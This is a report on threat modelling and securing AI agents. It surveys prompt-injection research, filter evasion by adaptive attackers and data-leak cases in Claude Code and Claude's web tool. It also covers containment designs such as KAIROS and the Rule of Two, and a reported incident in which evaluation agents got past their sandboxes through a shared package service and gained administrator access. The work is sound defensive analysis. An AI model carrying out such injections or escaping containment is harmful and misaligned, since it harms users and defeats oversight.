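The catalogues list decades-old software mistakes next to attacks that only work on a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes from research that traditional techniques can stop many attacks on agents, but some kinds of attack need new solutions. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack takes much the same view, which is also the premise of the course he is announcing. He thinks the truth lies between two camps among the practitioners whom the training firm Shostack + Associates talks to. One camp believes that AI security is nothing new and adds a checklist to its existing process, while the other believes that AI needs entirely new frameworks and methods. A team can get a more useful answer by considering each practice separately.

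### Practices that need little change

An operating system can restrict a program without knowing how the program works or whether its author was honest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating a model the same way, with ordinary code outside the model checking each of its requests against a policy. Eight familiar practices fit this approach.

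| Practice | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Access control | The order lookup returns only the sender's own orders |
| Least privilege | The lookup account can read orders but not edit them |
| Secrets management | API keys and payment credentials stay in the retailer's code, never in a prompt |
| Supplier checks | The retailer asks about data retention and model changes, and fixes the version of the client library |
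| Sandboxing | The code that handles output can connect only to the systems it needs |
| Rate limits | Each sender has a daily limit on messages and on what they cost to answer |
| Logging | A store that the assistant cannot edit keeps inputs, tool calls and the model version |
| Untrusted output | Code checks an order number before using it in a database query |

The researchers applied such principles to eleven published attacks on products including Copilot, ChatGPT and Devin. In all eleven, the system failed to control where information flowed, and in at least six the agent had more permissions than it needed. These counts don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose the attacks, and a missing control is easier to spot after an attack. But the mistakes are familiar. Claude Code's developers overlooked one way for data to leave the machine, as administrators of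 ordinary servers sometimes do. The tool asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. A planted instruction could use ping's address lookup to leak an API key.

Some of these practices need small adjustments for models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving an agent a purpose-built file search instead of the standard "find" command, which can also run code on the files it finds. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes verifying agents, datasets, tools and pipelines separately, instead of trusting them because they belong to the same system. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies rate limits to incoming requests and outgoing calls, and adds a circuit breaker, which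 stops calls to a failing model supplier before they waste money. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), retrieved text and model output are treated only as data and can never authorise an action.

### Input validation without a grammar

Developers can validate an order number because they know what a valid one looks like, but they can't validate a complaint this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to grammar. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that separates instructions from data, which natural language lacks.

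Filters for prompt injection therefore have to guess from the wording, which an attacker can change. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28% succeeded when an automated attacker could rewrite each one over six rounds. In one case, the planted text read like an ordinary billing notice with new payment details, and the agent paid the attacker. PIGuard and a similar filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed. Even when there was no attack, this reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half.

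False claims are even harder to filter. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed an authorisation the user had never given. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt Guard was not built to spot false claims, so the result shows a large gap in what such filters cover.

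The retailer can still limit an email's length and reject dangerous attachments. But it can strictly validate only the model's output, by requiring a real order number and a reason from a fixed list.

### Patching

A software patch usually fixes a particular vulnerability for everyone who installs it. A supplier can retrain a model to resist known attacks, but a reworded attack may still work. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

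Retraining can also make other behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither model should have sent any email. When an incoming email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama replied 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. When asked in a separate test to flag suspicious emails, Llama flagged 90% of the injections and SecAlign 55%.

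A team should therefore repeat all its tests when the model changes, including those unrelated to the flaw. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can update a hosted model under the same name, so the team may not know when the model has changed. The retailer uses a dated version, which helps until the supplier retires it. The retailer can patch its own code in the usual way, and a fix that restricts the order lookup to the sender's orders will still work with the next model.

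### Testing

A model can produce different outputs from the same email on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. Test reports should give the number of failures and runs, the model version, and how many attempts the attacker had.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can retry. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in tests of indirect injection against coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The real figures are lower, probably because some cases were much harder to attack than others. A team therefore has to test repeated attempts directly, because it can't calculate the risk from persistent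 attackers using a single-attempt rate.

Averages can also hide the worst case. Suppose the retailer runs 50 test emails 20 times each and sees four failures in 1,000 runs. If all four came from the same email, that email caused a failure in 20% of its runs, even though the overall rate is only 0.4%. The refund code still needs only ordinary tests, because it should reject a refund for someone else's order every time.

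### Severity and incident response

Security teams rate a vulnerability's severity to decide how urgently to fix it. For prompt injection, rating the model alone would be of little use, because the same planted instruction might only spoil a draft in one version of the support assistant but trigger a €100 payment in another. The retailer should instead rate the whole path, including who can send the text and the largest loss it could cause.

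The task also affects how easily an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues found that, with no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. The rate was 63.9% when the user named the action but not all the details, and 43.3% when the user gave both. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, and the pattern was absent from one of three sets of tasks in a second benchmark. Still, the support assistant's standing task is to deal with whatever the email asks for, so the retailer should rate it as one of the easier targets.

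Much of incident response stays the same. If the assistant starts paying false refunds, the payments team can revoke its access to the refund function while it continues to answer questions. Finding the cause is harder, because giving the model the same email again may not reproduce the failure. Investigators need the exact text sent to the model, the model version and every tool call. They should then search other emails, help articles and any stored memories for the same planted text. Since the supplier may have no fix, the retailer should restore access only after changing its own code so that the planted text can't trigger a refund.

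### Six designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they look for narrower agents that are useful and resist injection. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Unlike NCC Group's rule, which limits what a model can reach, this principle applies to what a piece of text can make the agent do.

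The paper offers six patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Changing the plan after learning something new |
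| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; a later step combines the answers | Open-ended comparison between documents |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Decisions that depend on the details of the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | Tasks that nobody can fully program in advance |
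| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to everything the user wrote |

Some of these practices protect only part of a task. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, and the assistant plans its actions before it reads the calendar. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's content.

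Planning first also assumes that the person making the request is honest, but the retailer's main threat is the customer who writes the email. One of the paper's ten case studies is a support chatbot for a furniture retailer, for which the paper recommends the action selector and context minimisation. The chatbot can do only what customers could do on the website, such as filing a return.

### A refund flow with less context

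In the original flow, the customer's email went to the model three times, and the model named the amount of the refund. With context minimisation, the retailer could handle the broken kettle like this:

1. The retailer's code matches the sender to a customer account. It gives the model the email and a list of that customer's recent purchases, without any delivery notes.
2. The model returns an item from the list and a reason from a fixed set, such as "arrived damaged" or "something else".
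3. The code discards the email. It checks that the item qualifies for a refund and takes the amount from the order record.
4. If the claim passes, the code pays up to €100, within the monthly cap. Otherwise it sends the claim to a person.
5. A new model call receives the outcome, the name of the item and the help article for that reason, and writes the reply.

An instruction hidden in the email can affect only step 2, where at worst it can select a different item or reason. It can't change the amount or reach the model that writes the reply. This limit depends on the fixed choices. In a case study of a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a free-text summary could carry an injection past the point where the system removes the original message.

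The reply will be less personal, since it can't mention that the kettle was a birthday present. If the customer also asked about a late parcel, the model has to choose "something else" so that a person answers.

The retailer can't send too many cases to people, though. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in production asked users to approve actions as they happened. It warns that people who see too many requests stop reading them. If 1% of the retailer's messages needed approval, staff would make 20,000 decisions a month, which at a minute each would take about 333 hours, or the work of two full-time employees.

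### How well defences outside the model hold up

Defences that restrict an agent's actions have so far withstood adaptive attacks better than filters. Ma and colleagues used an automated attacker that succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini with no defence. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules derived from the user's request, reduced the success rate to 7.7%. DRIFT, which also uses a model to judge instructions, reduced it to 6.4%.

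These defences can make an agent much less useful. DRIFT lowered the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed by 18 percentage points. Progent lowered completion by at most 7 points on the same tasks. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models that Ma and colleagues tested with Progent completed fewer than 7% of them.

Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS to avoid this drawback. It runs the whole agent in an isolated environment and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. When the policy can't determine whether an action is safe, KAIROS can often hold the action while the agent keeps working. A second model or a person then decides whether to release it, with more evidence about what the action leads to. NCC Group warns against letting one model validate another's output, but in KAIROS the second model can release only actions that the policy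 left undecided.

On one benchmark, KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. A stricter version that refused every undecided action halved the number of completed tasks. On another benchmark, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.8% of attacks. That attacker didn't know how KAIROS worked, so one that did might succeed more often. Both benchmarks used simulated tools, so they tested the system's decisions but not the strength of its isolation.

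Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops agent security tools, tested Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to mislead Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that this last attack may have been weak, because its gentler wording might have made the agent less likely to obey.

In these tests, the better defences let through a few per cent of attacks. No defence that kept the agent useful stopped every attack, so the retailer still needs a cap on refunds.

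### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

Human testers now rarely fool recent frontier models, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of AI agents still find attacks that work, and that more capable attackers do better.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks may remain possible however good models become. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The assistant sees the same evidence whether or not that statement is true. If it pays with probability q, it pays fraudulent claims at rate q and refuses genuine ones at rate 1 − q. These two error rates always add up to 1, so making the assistant more cautious lowers the first only by raising the second by the same amount.

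The argument holds only if the assistant can't check the claim. If the company records approvals in its expenses system, the assistant can look there and tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say their proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work more independently. In their test, an automated attacker got an email assistant to send unauthorised messages in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, often by inventing an earlier message from the user. The assistant had no way to check who had written that message.

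*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that such defences offer no guarantee. The evidence better supports this weaker claim, which is enough to base a system's design on.

A company can limit the damage even if its model can be fooled. Hempel and colleagues designed KAIROS to confine even an entirely hostile agent, provided that every route out passes through the monitor. Similarly, if every malicious email fooled the retailer's model, the redesigned refund flow would still let each sender claim only for items on the matched account, once per item and for no more than the price paid. The monthly cap would limit the total.

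Containment can fail too. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation, with some of their safeguards switched off, broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with each other and get around the limits on their internet access. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete controls rather than an inherent weakness of containment. The incident shows that a team has to examine shared services as carefully as direct connections.

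Controls on actions also don't prevent harmful text, such as a promise of a longer return period than the policy allows. The retailer could reduce this risk by having its code insert return periods and other policy terms from an approved list, so that the model writes only the sentences around them.

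## How can threat patterns be packaged for engineers with little time?

The retailer's security engineers now know which abuses recur and which controls limit them, but the developer who adds the next tool to the support assistant may know none of this and have only half an hour to spare. A longer document won't help; one of the Dutch specialists doubted that teams read their existing training material.

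### Why guidance goes unused

On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack writes that most guidance on AI risk isn't worth the time it takes to read. Often it isn't clear which situation the guidance covers. Besides the three ways of running a model, he distinguishes four uses (attack, defence, business products and software development), which makes 12 combinations. The support assistant fits one of them, a business product that calls a model by API, so even excellent advice on protecting training data doesn't help its developers.

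He also complains that some guidance has no real content, that committees contradict themselves or won't set priorities, and that readers get tasks nobody will fund or complete. The retailer can turn each complaint into a test for its own guidance.

| Complaint | Test |
|---|---|
| The situation is unclear | Can an engineer tell from the inventory record, within a minute, whether the advice applies? |
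| The advice has no content | Could a plausible design fail to follow it? |
| Nothing comes first | Does an engineer with one hour know where to start? |
| Nobody will fund or finish the task | Can the person responsible finish it with the time, information and authority they have? |

Shostack gives regularly monitoring and reviewing a model's outputs as one example of an unfunded task. Reading only 1% of the retail assistant's replies, at half a minute each, would take the retailer's staff about 167 hours a month, or one full-time employee's hours. The support team is more likely to complete a smaller task, such as comparing 50 replies with the returns policy on the first Monday of each month.

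Guidance can show engineers which controls they can implement and still give them tasks they can't finish. For each control in its Secure AI Framework, Google states whether the creators of a model or its users can implement it. But its one-line description of input validation, "block or restrict adversarial queries", sets a task no team can finish, because attackers can reword their text.

### A pattern on one page

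A threat pattern that passes all four tests can fit in eight fields on one page. Here is one for the retailer's most pressing problem.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Hidden instructions in customer emails |
| Applies when | Outsiders can write text that the model reads, and the model can call a tool or send outsiders text that draws on private data |
| Review question | If the sender of an email could dictate the model's entire output, what is the most they could get? |
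| Acceptable answer | "Their own order details, and refunds on their own purchases, once per item, for no more than the price paid and within the monthly cap." "The system prompt forbids it" and "we filter emails" are not acceptable |
| Default control | Code outside the model checks every tool call against the sender's account. Reason: a filter can miss a reworded instruction, but this check doesn't depend on wording |
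| Test | Replace the model with a small program that requests another customer's order, then a second refund for the same item. The code must refuse both every time |
| Owner | Head of support products; payments team for the refund check |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if anyone adds a tool, a memory or a new source of text |

The review question assumes that the attack has succeeded, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is. Shostack gives that estimate as an example of a task that readers can't complete. The sample answer lets someone without security training judge the reply, much like the question format the Johns Hopkins researchers proposed for AI bills of materials.

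The test needs no attack text and no model. It checks the code that has to work even when the model fails, so it gives the same result on every run and takes almost no effort to repeat. It can't show how often the model follows planted instructions, which the retailer would have to measure separately.

If a team has no acceptable answer, it adopts the default control. It may propose another, but that must pass the same test. The default saves a busy team from designing a defence from scratch.

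### Choosing patterns by rule

Even one-page patterns become a burden if every team has to read all of them. The inventory can do the selecting. Each pattern p has a condition C_p, which is true or false for a system's inventory record r. The system's reading list is then

L(r) = {p : C_p(r) is true}.

For the email pattern, the condition is

C = outside input AND (tools OR (private data AND outside output)).

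Suppose the retailer's library contains 12 patterns, made up of the eight recurring abuses and the four older attacks on trained models. Besides the support assistant, the retailer has an internal summariser. An employee pastes in a report that a colleague wrote, and the hosted model returns a plain-text summary. The summariser has no tools, retrieval or memory.

| Pattern | Condition | Support assistant | Summariser |
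|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | As above | Yes | No |
| More rights than the user | The model can reach data or tools that the person writing to it cannot | Yes | No |
| Poisoned articles and memories | The system stores text that outsiders can influence and adds it to later requests | Yes, delivery notes | No |
| Tampered components | Outside code or model files run with the company's permissions | Yes, client library | Yes, client library |
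| Output that another program executes | A browser, database or other program interprets the output | Yes | No |
| Exposed prompts | Outsiders can read the output | Yes | No |
| Costly messages | Outsiders can trigger model calls | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers | Someone may act on the output without checking it | Yes | Yes |
| Four attacks on trained models | The company trains or adapts a model, or uses one to detect fraud or banned content | No | No |

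At ten minutes per pattern, reviewing the assistant's eight patterns would take 80 minutes and reviewing the summariser's two would take 20. The security team should also rank the patterns by the worst loss each could cause, so that a developer with only 20 minutes for the assistant starts with hidden instructions and excessive rights.

The lists change as the systems change. If employees start pasting in suppliers' documents, outsiders can influence the summariser's input, but the email pattern still doesn't apply because the model has no tools and only an employee sees the summary. If a developer then adds web search, the pattern's condition is met, and the pattern appears on the list as soon as someone updates the record.

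Selecting the right patterns depends on an accurate, complete record. It is safest to treat a field marked "unknown" as meeting the condition. An incomplete record then produces a longer list, which gives the team a reason to fill in the missing fields. Large public catalogues generally leave more of the selection to the reader. For example, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, which has more than 70 authors, refers readers to a section on risk analysis.

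### Rules short enough to remember

Some advice fits in one sentence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that the safe response to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is to avoid it, not to filter the content. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. The trifecta is essentially the condition of a single threat pattern, without the pattern's question, control and test.

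The rule is particularly useful to people who assemble their own systems. Suppliers fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But if a user connects one company's email tool to another's file search and a third's web browser, no single supplier can fix the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

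- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own, but only with human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's example is a bot that reads its user's inbox and sends email. Its developers could let it read only trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

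The support assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails (A), has access to orders and the payment system (B), and pays refunds and sends replies (C). Approving 1% of its messages would occupy two employees, so approving all of them would take about 200. Removing A would mean ignoring customers. Without B, the assistant could explain the returns policy but not find a parcel.

The redesigned refund flow nearly satisfies the rule by splitting the work between two model calls. The first has A and B but can only choose from fixed lists, and the second has B and C but never receives the email. Because the first call's choice can still lead to a payment, the retailer also has to rely on Meta's exception, using the check against the order record as validation.

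Both rules miss some risks. The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison accepts in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he praises Meta's rule for also covering changes of state. If the assistant could pay refunds but not read private data, it would pass Willison's test and could still pay a fraudster. The limits Meta lists for its own rule include agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in a reply. At the retailer, the rule would not stop an invented returns period or a flood of expensive emails.

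The properties are also yes-or-no, so property B applies equally whether the assistant can read one customer's orders or everyone's. NCC Group's rule distinguishes these cases because it compares the model's access with the writer's. Meta's rule counts properties within a session, so it can miss instructions saved to memory in an earlier session. Meta doesn't say whether saving to memory counts as changing state.

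A team can also misread the rule. It allows A and C together, and Meta's example of that combination is an agent in a test environment. A team that thought B meant only private data might approve an agent that edits the company's public website after reading strangers' comments.

Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026 with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which decides on such requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The developers were approving a coding agent's commands, but support staff who approve thousands of routine refund claims could easily become just as inattentive.

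Short rules work best as a first check. A developer can apply the Rule of Two in a minute during a meeting, and a system with all three properties clearly needs a closer look. A system with two may also need one, so passing the rule shouldn't end the review.

### What each format asks of an engineer

A security team can deliver the same pattern in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for a system the size of the support assistant.

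| Format | What the engineer does | Engineer's time | Work for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card deck | Discusses threats with colleagues, card by card | Half a day | Running the session, updating the cards |
| Reference architecture | Picks the nearest approved design and lists the differences | One or two hours | Designing and threat-modelling each architecture |
| Threat model as code | Edits a file when the design changes | Minutes per change | Maintaining the format and tools |
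| Build check | Nothing until a check fails | Usually none | Writing checks, handling false alarms |
| Approved platform | Builds on it | Almost none after the move | Running the platform and its controls |

**Card decks** take engineers the most time. PLOT4ai, created by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, has 138 threats in eight domains, according to appsecadventures' *PLOT4AI* (2025). Each card explains a threat and suggests mitigations, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and teams can use a printed deck, a digital deck or an assessment tool. At two minutes a card, the full deck would take more than four and a half hours. Only one domain is cybersecurity, so a security review could use far fewer cards, but the other cards may cover problems that security engineers tend to overlook, such as discrimination.

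OWASP Cornucopia, an older deck for ordinary software, is a game in which players earn points for threats that the group agrees could affect its system. A deck's main advantage is the conversation it prompts. For example, a support agent who would never open a threat catalogue might mention during a game that customers sometimes forward entire email threads. But printed cards go out of date. An earlier version of the PLOT4ai library had 86 threats, so a deck printed from it would lack at least 52 of the current threats. PLOT4ai also publishes its cards as a machine-readable file, which a team could filter with rules like those above.

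**Reference architectures** save developers time because AI systems have much in common. Cox (2025), in *Threat Modeling AI*, notes that predictive, generative and agentic systems each have standard architectural patterns. If the security team has already analysed an assistant that reads outside email and calls two tools, a developer building a similar system only has to explain how it differs. However, developers may choose the nearest architecture because it is approved and overlook the differences.

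**Threat models as code** make those differences easier to see. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a nonprofit that brings together banks, regulators and technology companies, develops CALM, a format for describing a system's architecture in a structured text file. In its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, FINOS says teams can attach controls to individual components and keep a history of approved versions. A company can then check whether the software it runs still matches the design it approved. FINOS expects the two to diverge more often when AI agents write the code.

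**Build checks** automate that comparison. Each time the retailer's developers build the assistant, software could compare the tools in the code with those in the inventory record and stop the release if it finds a new one. It could also run the refund test from the one-page pattern. Developers spend no time on security until a check fails, and then they have a specific problem to fix. But software can check only what someone has written as a rule, so people still have to decide whether a help article is misleading or whether €5,000 is a sensible monthly cap.

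**Approved platforms** require the least work from engineers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for instance, restricts the network requests through which an injected instruction could send data out. Willison likes it because the restrictions don't rely on an AI system's judgement, although OpenAI's security chief says it won't suit everyone because it reduces functionality. The retailer could similarly build its own developers a shared gateway to the model, with logging, a spending limit for each sender and no direct access to payments.

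A flaw in a platform affects everyone who uses it. Claude's web-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which keeps a planted instruction from making Claude put private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher obtained a user's name, home city and employer by building a site on which Claude spelled them out, following one link for each letter. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links, so users got the fix without reviewing anything. If each company had written its own web tool, each would have had to find the flaw itself.

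The retailer should therefore put the controls every assistant needs into a platform and use build checks to catch changes. Developers can then spend their half-hour on the few questions that depend on the product, such as who may receive a refund. Card sessions are worth the time mainly for new kinds of system, where nobody yet knows which questions to ask.

### The FINOS framework

FINOS has tried to offer most of these formats together, starting from a long catalogue. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) announced 34 risks and mitigations in 33,827 words, which would take more than two hours to read at an ordinary pace. The third version, *AI Governance Framework* (FINOS, 2026), has 24 risks and 25 mitigations.

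Some entries would suit the retailer well, such as one about a customer-service agent that gains access to a payment interface and makes transfers after misreading a request or following an injected instruction. Another, on runaway costs, compares possible limits and gives the drawback of each. A company-wide spending cap, for example, needs no code and reliably stops the losses, but it can shut down the service if someone sets it too low.

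Other tasks suit only large organisations. The framework suggests detecting leaks by planting harmless markers in data sent to models, then continuously monitoring public websites and the dark web for them. A bank might pay for this monitoring, but a mid-sized retailer almost certainly wouldn't. That is reasonable for a framework written for financial institutions, but a company in another industry can't adopt the list unchanged.

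FINOS provides *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* to help users select risks. The user considers the purpose, data, model, effects of the output, regulation and security, then identifies controls and records a decision. This can reveal issues that a fixed condition would miss, such as a legal duty to explain why a customer was refused a loan. But it takes longer than running a rule on an inventory record, and two teams could produce different lists of risks for the same system.

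FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes a pipeline that links the catalogue to working software. A bank classifies the use case by risk, selects controls, describes the architecture in CALM, and checks the controls on every build. While the system runs, other software enforces human sign-off and records evidence. The pipeline addresses a problem that FINOS says practitioners will recognise, where policy documents include human oversight but the running system does not. At the retailer, this would happen if the policy required a person to approve refunds above €100 but the refund code never checked the amount.

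Citi has contributed a server that supplies the catalogue, reference architectures and a classification of use cases to AI agents that draft risk assessments. FINOS (2026) treats the drafts as preliminary and expects people to review them. FINOS also told the Financial Stability Board that approving an architecture in advance greatly shortens the wait before release. This is plausible because reviewers examine a design once instead of for every project, but faster approval doesn't mean that reviewers found more threats.

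### Old lists and unthinking reviews

One objection is that lists go out of date and people stop thinking once they have one. The FINOS framework offers some evidence for the first point. Its second version needed six new pairs of risks and mitigations to cover agents. Its third version cites both the 2025 and 2026 editions of OWASP's list, so "LLM03" means different risks in different entries. FINOS's page mapping the framework to OWASP's agent list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, shows only six of the ten risks. The four missing risks include tool misuse and privilege abuse, although FINOS has closely related entries of its own.

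FINOS versions its catalogue and keeps updating it so that it stays current. Maintainers of a smaller library can do the same by giving each pattern a review date. When the date passes, the software should warn the owner but keep selecting the pattern, because a missed review doesn't remove the threat. If nobody will own a pattern, the security team should take it over or deliberately retire it.

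Meta wrote the Rule of Two to apply only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Models have improved considerably since then. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent and representative, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop a plausible instruction to run a malicious software package.

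The retailer uses a different application, so it would need its own results before relaxing the email pattern. It should keep the order check in any case, because the check also prevents accidental leaks. Engineers can more easily see why to keep a control when the pattern includes the reason for it. In April 2026, US banking regulators removed generative and agentic AI from the scope of their guidance on model risk, as the FINOS framework records. A bank that had a control only because the guidance required it would have had no reason to keep it, but the change would not have affected a control justified by the risk of an agent transferring a customer's money.

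Developers may copy the acceptable answer without checking whether it is true, which is one reason to include a test that fails if the code doesn't match the answer. They may also change the inventory record so that a pattern doesn't apply, for example by describing the refund function as a "notification". The retailer can make this harder by taking the list of tools and permissions from the code and account settings rather than from a form.

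Unusual systems should go to a security engineer for a full threat-modelling session. Software can recognise some of them because their records contain a value that no pattern's condition covers. If the retailer let the assistant answer phone calls, the record would list speech as an input, which no pattern in a library written for email and documents would cover. If one system in ten needed a full review of 16 hours and the other nine took an hour each, ten systems would take 25 hours, compared with 160 if every system had a full review.

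Other unusual systems will have ordinary records, so each review should end by asking the team what could go wrong that none of these patterns covers. Answering takes a few minutes, and if several teams give the same answer, the security team should write a new pattern.

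## Do packaged and automated threat models find the threats that matter?

A developer can work through the retailer's one-page patterns quickly, but the review is of little use if it misses serious threats. A company can judge a review by the share of real threats it finds (recall), the share of listed threats that are real (precision), the time it takes, and whether anyone changes the design afterwards.

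Suppose the support assistant has 12 real threats and a developer lists 20, of which 9 are correct. Recall is 9/12, or 75%, and precision is 9/20, or 45%. If colleagues need ten minutes to dismiss each of the 11 wrong entries, they spend almost two hours on them. Recall also gives every threat equal weight. It would matter little if the developer missed three ways to provoke a rude reply, but overlooking the lack of a monthly cap on refunds could cost thousands of euros.

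Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check each threat on a list. To measure recall, researchers have to know about every threat, including those nobody listed. They usually rely on a list made by experts, who also overlook threats, or on a test system with known flaws. Some studies don't measure recall. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, compared the precision of two ways of applying STRIDE and the number of correct threats each produced per hour.

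### Methods that people apply by hand

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. The students learned the method without much difficulty, but applying it took a long time and they overlooked many threats.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran a larger trial with more than 250 students and professionals, which Mead (2018) describes in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*. Teams analysed a drone and an aircraft-maintenance app, and the researchers compared their findings with threat types that professionals had identified. The 13 teams that used STRIDE got very uneven results. The 23 teams that used Security Cards, a deck for brainstorming about attackers and their methods, found the most threat types between them, but their results also varied widely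 and included many false positives. The other 17 teams invented an attacker with motives and skills, then worked out what that person would do. They found fewer threat types, but the teams tended to find the same ones.

No method in the trial led teams to report most of the valid threats. Neither system contained a language model, so the trial is only indirect evidence about AI card decks such as PLOT4ai. Still, it suggests that a single card session can't replace a full review.

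*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied seven automotive experts in more realistic conditions. The experts worked in two teams to analyse a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. After three hours of training, each team had two three-hour sessions to draw a diagram and list threats. The team of three used ordinary STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end. The team of four used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first mark the most valuable assets on the diagram and then look only for threats to those assets.

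| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 | – |
| Correct | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | – |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | – |

The two teams found about the same number of correct threats, but the STRIDE team missed half of the high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found. The study reports a precision of 100% for both teams because it excludes vague entries. Counting them as wrong would reduce the STRIDE team's precision to 44%. One such entry read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat in enough detail for someone to act on it.

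The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. The STRIDE team found 6 of the other team's 13 threats, or 46%. If its 12 correct threats are also 46% of all threats, the total is about 26, and the teams found only 19 between them. This assumes all threats are equally easy to find, which is unlikely. If some are much harder to find than others, the total is probably higher.

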